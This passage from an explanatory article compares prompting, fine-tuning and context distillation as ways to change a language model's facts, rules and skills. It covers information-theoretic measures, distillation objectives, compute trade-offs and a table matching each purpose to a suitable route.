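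Chlon and Huang used this to find that GPT-2's decoding loss was at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token when it learned from context. They attribute this loss to incomplete prior repair, meaning that the context didn't fully adjust GPT-2's general expectations to the kind of text it was reading. Fine-tuning adjusted them further.

They also devised a test for choosing between the two routes. It compares the routes' predictions on one new question at a time and stops once the evidence for one route is strong enough. Across 32 comparisons with GPT-2, it picked the better route in 61,948 of 64,000 sequences of questions, or 96.8%. In simulations where neither route was better, it wrongly picked one as better at most 3.3% of the time.

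The formula is an identity that holds for any model, so it can't predict which route will work better before someone measures them. Separating its three terms requires the true probabilities, which researchers know for constructed tasks but not for ordinary text. The test requires only the model's predictions on questions with known answers, so it is more practical for developers.

More material can also make predictions worse. Chlon and Huang tested a network that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. A patch that included a particular feature of a chair reduced the bits needed to encode that feature from 4.99 to 0.05. Eight patches that missed the feature raised the number to 9.06. The extra points removed no information, so the network must have stored or used the information less well, much as long or distracting prompts can hurt a language model's performance.

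### Using a context to train the model

If a model reasons well about facts in its context but poorly about facts in its weights, a developer can have it reason about the facts in context and then train it on the results. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the full dataset and asked what followed from each document in combination with the others. They then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data.

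With the extra data, fine-tuning did nearly as well as context on the celebrity reversals, where it had previously scored almost nothing, and often did better than context on the invented hierarchy. The two methods no longer use equal amounts of computation, because generating the inferences and training on them takes extra. But the inferences contain no facts from outside the original dataset, so the earlier failures must have come from how the model learned the facts.

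Context distillation skips the written inferences and copies the model's predictions directly. A developer gives the original model a context $C$ and a range of questions $q$, and then trains a copy to make the same predictions without the context. The training adjusts the copy's weights $\theta'$ to minimize

$$\text{average over } q \text{ of } \; \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid C,q)\;\|\;p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid q)\big)$$

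The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows the more they differ. If the original model gives "forest" 90% and "hospital" 10% when it has the glossary, the copy learns to give 90% and 10% without it. Distillation therefore preserves the old association's interference along with the new definition. A developer who wants to reduce that interference has to improve the prompt first or train on the correct answers instead.

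The training questions determine how far the change spreads. Training only on questions about the glossary does nothing to preserve the ordinary meaning of "doctor" elsewhere. Mixing in unrelated questions, paired with the original model's usual answers, can limit the damage, as it did in Sutradhar and Roger's experiments. But without the glossary, nothing in a new prompt indicates which meaning applies. Distillation therefore works better for a rule that should always hold than for a definition that applies to one document.

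Chlon and Huang also calculate how much information the weights must hold to replace a context. Suppose the context contains one of 1,024 equally likely passwords and the model always repeats it correctly. Its answers carry ten bits of information about the context, and fixed weights that come within one bit of those predictions must store at least nine bits. When GPT-2 was given one of 4,096 possible tables of facts, its outputs carried 5.14 bits about which table it was. Storage is therefore unlikely to prevent a developer from distilling a short rule, but it is harder to get the copy to apply the rule to questions outside its training.

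Hypernetworks such as Doc-to-LoRA need no separate training run for each document, but the adapters they generate often fail to override strong priors. Another approach leaves the information in the prompt and trains the model to use it better. Query-only training does this for one document at a time. If the model is instead trained on exercises like those with swapped labels and invented word endings, the developer can later change the definitions in the prompt without retraining it.

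### Choosing by purpose

Whether prompting or training takes less computation depends mainly on how often people use the material. Ghosh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning takes a lot of computation during training, while prompting takes a lot each time the model answers. As a rough rule, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one. Training on the 20 million synthetic tokens that Slocum and colleagues used for each claim would then take as much computation as reading 60 million tokens of prompt. A 20-token definition would reach that total after three million requests, and a 10,000-token rulebook would reach it after 6,000.

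This leaves out the resources needed to write the training documents and to train on the ordinary web pages mixed in with them. It also leaves out the computation saved by storing a repeated prompt's keys and values between requests. Both omissions make training look more efficient, compared with prompting, than it is. But elaborate prompting can also use many tokens. *Ask Before You Answer* reports that one method, in which a model develops skills for each context by practicing against itself, used 2.4 to 3.1 million tokens per task on a related benchmark.

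For a rule that applies to all users, a developer can start with an instruction, which is easy to test and withdraw, and distill it into the model's weights only if it is long and unlikely to change. Training suits a new skill better when there are many examples of the finished task. If the model already has the parts of the skill and only has to combine them, a prompt may be enough. For a changed fact, the choice between prompting and training depends on whether the model must keep to the fact when someone disputes it.

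| Purpose | Suitable route | Strength | Scope | Persistence | Side effects | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary definition | Prompt | Usually enough to change the answer, with some interference from strong priors | One document or conversation | Ends with the context | The ordinary meaning can return after a reminder | A few tokens per request |
| One changed fact, for ordinary questions | Prompt | Good for direct and indirect questions, weak under challenge | Requests that include the fact | Ends with the context | Later instructions can cancel it | A sentence to a few paragraphs per request |
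| One changed fact that must survive a challenge | Fine-tuning on many varied documents | High, except for egregious claims | All requests | Lasts until someone removes the adapter or retrains the model | The model may accept other false claims more easily | Little or nothing extra per request, after a large initial cost |
| A rule applied to all users | System prompt, then distillation if the rule is long and stable | Good for a clear instruction, less reliable for many detailed rules at once | All requests that carry the prompt, or all requests after distillation | As long as the developer sends the prompt or keeps the new weights | A prompt competes with other text for attention; distillation can spread the rule too far | The full length of the rule per request, until distillation |
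| A new skill | Fine-tuning on many examples, including varied requests | High for tasks like the examples, uncertain for others | All requests | Lasts until someone removes the adapter or retrains the model | Unrelated answers may change | Little or nothing extra per request, after the initial training |
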